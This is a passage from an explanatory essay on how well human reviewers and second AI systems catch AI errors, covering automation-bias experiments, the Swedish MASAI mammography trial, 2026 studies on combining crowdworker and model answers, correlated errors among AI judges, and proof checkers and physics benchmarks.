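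A company could do the same with AI output. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 answers and the company adds 500 answers with planted errors. If this raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the reviewer catches two more real errors and does 5% more work. The company can also use the planted errors to measure the catch rate, which it couldn't learn from ten real errors. The measurement holds only for errors like those planted. A reviewer who trains on invented towns and upside-down dates will get better at spotting those, and perhaps no better at spotting wrong doses. The company must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

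Another remedy is to have reviewers answer before they see the AI's view. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first gave a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The remedy therefore raises both the catch rate and the false-override rate. These radiologists were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first suits the Kleding case, where most consultants were right without GPT-4, but would be a poor choice where the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer.

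In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them wait for it or request it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. People liked the most effective versions least, so if a hospital introduced them, the doctors who needed them most would probably complain.

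The evidence for checklists is weaker than their popularity suggests. In another experiment by Braz and colleagues, with 150 developers in 2022, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a security hole. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the code and the hole in it. The gain came from a single clear instruction, as the gorilla experiment would lead us to expect.

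Dratsch also suggested remedies in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, such as showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of them. Showing probabilities won't help when the system gives a wrong answer a high probability, and low probabilities may have reassured Chen's readers too much. Accountability has better support. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measures such as rotating overseers and training them to recognise their own fatigue, which casinos already do with dealers.

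### One reader with AI, or two readers

If second reviewers are often inattentive, an organisation might lose little by cutting the second review. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested a system with fewer second readings on about 106,000 women from 2021 to 2022. For a randomly chosen half of the women, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, in the riskier cases, marks on suspicious areas.

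| | Two readers | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women called back | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The new arrangement found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some cancers would never have caused harm, and 23 of the 76 extra ones were at the earliest stage, still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, so the number of interval cancers, those that come to light between two screenings, is more informative. Many interval cancers are tumours that a reader missed or that grew quickly. In the trial's final results, published in January 2026, their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand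 to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a rise of 20%, which they narrowly did.

This is much stronger evidence than a reader study, because the radiologists were treating real patients and cancer was as rare as usual. They may well have looked less carefully at mammograms with low scores, as Chen's readers did at the cancers the AI had missed. If so, the AI's help with other mammograms made up for it. The arrangement also assigns the second reader to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, where the rarity of cancer should reduce attention least.

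MASAI supports dropping the second reader for most women, but it didn't directly test dropping the first. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial can't settle whether AI would do better alone, as Emanuel and his co-authors argue. Testing that would require leaving low-scoring mammograms unread in one group. The trial would also have to be very large to detect a rare kind of tumour that the AI always misses, because one such cancer per 10,000 women would have added only about five to the 82 interval cancers.

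## Two large tests of combining human and AI judgement

The Swedish screening trial used an AI's scores to decide which mammograms should get a second reader. Organisations could do something similar with other work if people are often right where the AI is wrong and there is a way to identify those cases. Two studies from 2026 tested both conditions by separately collecting human and AI answers to the same questions.

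### How often people could correct the AI

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 1,886 questions from nine existing tests, covering fact-finding, long stories, graduate-level science, logic and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five online crowdworkers also answered each question. The researchers dropped 300 questions because the model got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the rest to tune rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and tested the rules on the other 952.

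Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), in which 416 crowdworkers answered 3,957 questions. Among other things, they judged statements about different countries' customs, decided whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and guessed which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The main AI was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

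| | GPT-5-mini and people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and people |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right where the AI was wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| AI right where people were wrong | about 28% | 15.5% |
| Right with perfect selection | about 78% | 78.0% |

Always using the human answer instead of Sonnet's would lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, gaining 12.7 and losing 15.5. Across the 3,957 questions, people would correct about 503 of Sonnet's wrong answers (a catch rate of 37%) and change about 613 of its right answers to wrong ones (a false-override rate of 24%). Using the human answers would still do less harm overall if each AI error did at least 22% more harm than a wrong override.

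Sonnet's error rate is high partly because the researchers looked at more than forty existing tests and kept only those on which a model scored below 70%. If an AI erred on 1% of cases and people corrected and spoiled its answers at the same rates as in the study, always using the human answers would gain 0.4 percentage points and lose 23. The real loss would probably be smaller, since people would find many of those cases easier too.

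Human and AI mistakes overlapped a good deal. People were right on about 62% of all questions but only 37% of those Sonnet got wrong, because many of the questions were hard for both. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the two percentages would have been about the same.

Specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes than crowdworkers did, especially in graduate-level science. But most organisations have one reviewer per case, and in the first study individuals were right 43.5% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority answer.

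Some raters may also have asked a chatbot. Xu and colleagues let people use AI tools but not rely on them exclusively, and Shi and colleagues don't know what outside help their raters used. Copying from a chatbot would make human errors more like the AI's, so people working without AI might be more useful than these figures suggest.

### Choosing between the two answers

Xu and colleagues asked the model and the people how confident they were, then tried rules such as using the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the best rules, 69.3% of the answers were right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The difference is about four questions out of 952, and the researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small.

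Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each, they reported whichever selection rule did best on the test questions, which makes the rules look better than they would in practice. Even so, the rules scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using the more accurate source, the people or the model, for every question.

On the pooled set of 3,163 held-out questions, one simple rule was slightly more accurate than Sonnet alone, scoring 67.9% compared with 67.0%. For each question, the rule measured how strongly the three people agreed and how consistently Sonnet gave the same answer in five tries, then used the more consistent source. Choosing perfectly between the two would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

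One problem is that an AI's stated confidence is only loosely related to whether it is right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time with Sonnet and about 68% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling the confidence scores to match the model's real success rate doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

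People also tend to do badly where the AI is unsure. GPT-5-mini had especially low confidence on 122 of Xu and colleagues' test questions. The model answered 37.7% of these correctly, and the majority answer among people was correct on 35.2%, so handing them all to people would have slightly lowered accuracy. Choosing perfectly between the two answers on each question would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, but low confidence alone isn't enough to identify which questions people will get right.

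The rules also never use the human answer when the AI is confidently wrong. In 39 cases, people correctly said that the household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction, while Sonnet accepted it in all five tries. Shi and colleagues' rule favoured the AI in a tie, so it kept Sonnet's answer in every case.

The form of Sonnet's answer was sometimes a better clue than confidence to whether Sonnet or the human raters were right. The questions about customs list four possible answers, and raters mark each as true or false. Usually exactly one is true. Among the questions that only one side got right, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked more than one answer as true. When it had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. Using the human answer only when Sonnet marked more than one as true would have raised its accuracy on this dataset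 by about 6 points. But the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new questions. Telling Sonnet that usually only one answer is true might work as well, without human raters.

Patterns like this may not carry over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that, in one set of factual questions, the 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong all needed only a single search. Shi and colleagues turned this and similar observations into instructions for a model that read each question and sent it either to people or to an AI, in this case GPT-5.4-mini. Accuracy was about 1 point lower on average than with the AI alone, which could be due to chance.

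Assigning a whole type of task to people is a cruder rule, but it worked better for the household robot. On the held-out robot questions, people were right 84.7% of the time and Sonnet 78.3%. Always using the human answer would have gained 6.4 points, while the best of the confidence rules reported for Sonnet and unassisted people gained 1 point. People were especially good at refusing dangerous instructions, and obeying one of those presumably does more harm than refusing a safe one. However, Gemini scored 83.6%, so switching from Sonnet to Gemini would have gained nearly as much.

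### When people see the AI's suggestions

Another approach is to show people the AI's suggestions and let them decide. Shi and colleagues gave a separate group of raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without Sonnet's confidence.

| People's accuracy | Without suggestions | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
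| Questions Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the people with suggestions corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. Choosing perfectly between their answers and Sonnet's would have given only about 72% accuracy, compared with 78% without suggestions. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would hardly notice this loss.

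Offering raters alternative answers did not help much. On the questions about chatbot replies, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another candidate was right. When raters picked a candidate in these cases, they chose the right one only 16% of the time, although they couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred.

The researchers also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and having Gemini fill in the parts it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

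This method could mislead people even when the model had the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish producer, without naming either. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. One of the three people working without suggestions found it, after almost ten minutes. Gemini also found it, but the screen showed only the smaller questions, some of them already filled in. The three people who worked from this screen each started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

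These comparisons were not randomised, as far as the records show. Shi and colleagues recruited each group in a separate study, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results. The suggestions were also sometimes worse than the answers of the AI whose accuracy the researchers measured. On two datasets, that AI could search the web, but the version that wrote the suggestions could not. On one of these datasets, a set of factual questions, people with Sonnet's suggestions did 26 points worse than people without them.

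Xu and colleagues got less discouraging results when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. Individuals' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, though the second rise could be due to chance. People were seldom right on the second group without help, so they had little accuracy to lose, but 61% of their answers to those questions still followed one of the model's suggestions.

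Shi and colleagues recommend testing AI help that shows evidence without giving a verdict. They cite a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw search results but not the AI's conclusion. This kind of help might also have suited the consultants working on the Kleding case.

### Compared with the older experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so nearly all the AI systems in it are much weaker than today's. The shortfall it found for people working with AI was an average, and results varied with the task and with whether people or the AI were better at it. MIT Sloan reports that combinations were most likely to succeed when people working alone outperformed the AI, and when the task was to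 create something.

Neither condition held in the two new studies. People were less accurate overall than the AI, and the tasks called for judgements rather than new content. So the studies' results are roughly what we would expect from the meta-analysis, even with newer models.

The new studies also help to explain the older result. A person who does worse with an AI's advice may have had nothing to add, or may have had the right answer and abandoned it. Both studies also collected answers from people who hadn't seen the AI's, and these people had something to add on 9% to 13% of the questions. But the selection rules missed most of these useful answers, and in the larger study, people who saw suggestions gave fewer of them.

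### A second AI as the checker

A second AI is faster and cheaper than three people and doesn't get tired. Its main drawback is that it tends to make the same mistakes as the first AI. Shi and colleagues measured error overlap with a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini but 0.41 between people and either model.

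On the held-out questions, Gemini was right on about 24% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and people were right on about 37%. People corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were slightly less accurate overall. With a second AI, someone also still has to decide which model is right when the two disagree.

Earlier work found a similar overlap across many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 of them. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared even more errors.

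An organisation that uses one AI to judge another can therefore underestimate the second AI's error rate, because the judge marks a wrong answer as right when it gives the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way. The judges also underrated more accurate models by marking some right answers as wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. Three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. But they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with this formula:

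independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers also made a panel of ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two different sets of instructions. With a correlation of 0.206, the panel was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three strong models, which had a correlation of 0.56.

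Weak judges can make a panel less accurate even when they add independence. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. The same problem arises when a human reviewer is much less accurate than the AI, as in Xu and colleagues' study.

Using a different kind of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another kind of automated judge, even when they had more time to reason. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this, since two judges appear to share an error when both are right and the official answer is wrong.

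### Proof checkers and software tests

Some work can be checked mechanically, by applying fixed rules instead of judging whether an answer looks right. A proof checker, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms, however convincing the accompanying explanation is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites two major results by AI agents, on the equations of fluid flow and on percolation, with proofs that such a program can check.

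Where such a check exists, it should usually come before a human or AI reviewer. It stays reliable after thousands of correct steps, and there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors as a language model. It also leaves less for people to check. A mathematician no longer has to read thousands of lines of proof, but still has to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should, because a checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

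Software tests are less complete. They compare a program's results with the expected ones only for chosen inputs, so they can miss errors those inputs don't trigger. If an AI misunderstands what a customer wants and writes both the program and the tests, the program may pass every test and still be wrong. A person can reduce this risk by writing down some expected results before seeing the code. For a payroll program, they could work out the pay of a few employees by hand, including one who started mid-month.

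Many of the questions in Shi and colleagues' study have answers that no program can prove, such as which of two chatbot replies a user preferred or whether a household instruction is too dangerous. Organisations will still need judgement for these questions, and can give their reviewers more time for them by leaving proofs, sums and citation searches to software.

### When the human answer is wrong

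Chandra and colleagues' own experiment shows how a human check can go wrong on difficult work. They collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. When an answer was a formula, they converted it to a number so that software could mark it without having to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

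The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers as wrong, but when they looked closer and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

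A reviewer who replaced Astra's answers with the original human solutions would therefore have corrected one answer and made several correct ones wrong. The specialists' mistakes were also plausible, and automatic marking couldn't catch them because it relied on the specialists' solutions.

Comparing the answers was still useful, because each disagreement gave the researchers a reason to look again. The comparison would not have revealed a mistake that Astra and a specialist had both made. Two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer when they separately calculate a number that nobody could guess, but some of the specialists had used AI tools, so their solutions weren't always fully independent.

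Specialists could still catch obvious mistakes by weaker agents. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper used five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, a mistake an expert would have noticed.

Other physics tests have had marking problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-mark models' answers. They found that some evaluations were broken and that models had come close to the top of leading benchmarks.

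Wrong reference answers could also affect Shi and colleagues' results. They required at least 90% of the reference answers in each dataset to be correct, so up to one in ten could be wrong. One question is about telling a household robot to slice a potato without guidance. The reference answer is that the robot should refuse, which they call debatable. Sonnet may therefore have been right on some of the 12.7% of questions where people seemed to correct it, and people may have been right on some of the 15.5%.

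For work as hard as the physics problems, a disagreement should therefore lead to a second look at both answers, not an automatic override. If an organisation records which side turns out to be right, it will learn how often its reviewers correct the AI and how often they would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those records won't include cases where the reviewer and the AI agree on a wrong answer, so the organisation also needs to check a sample of their agreements.
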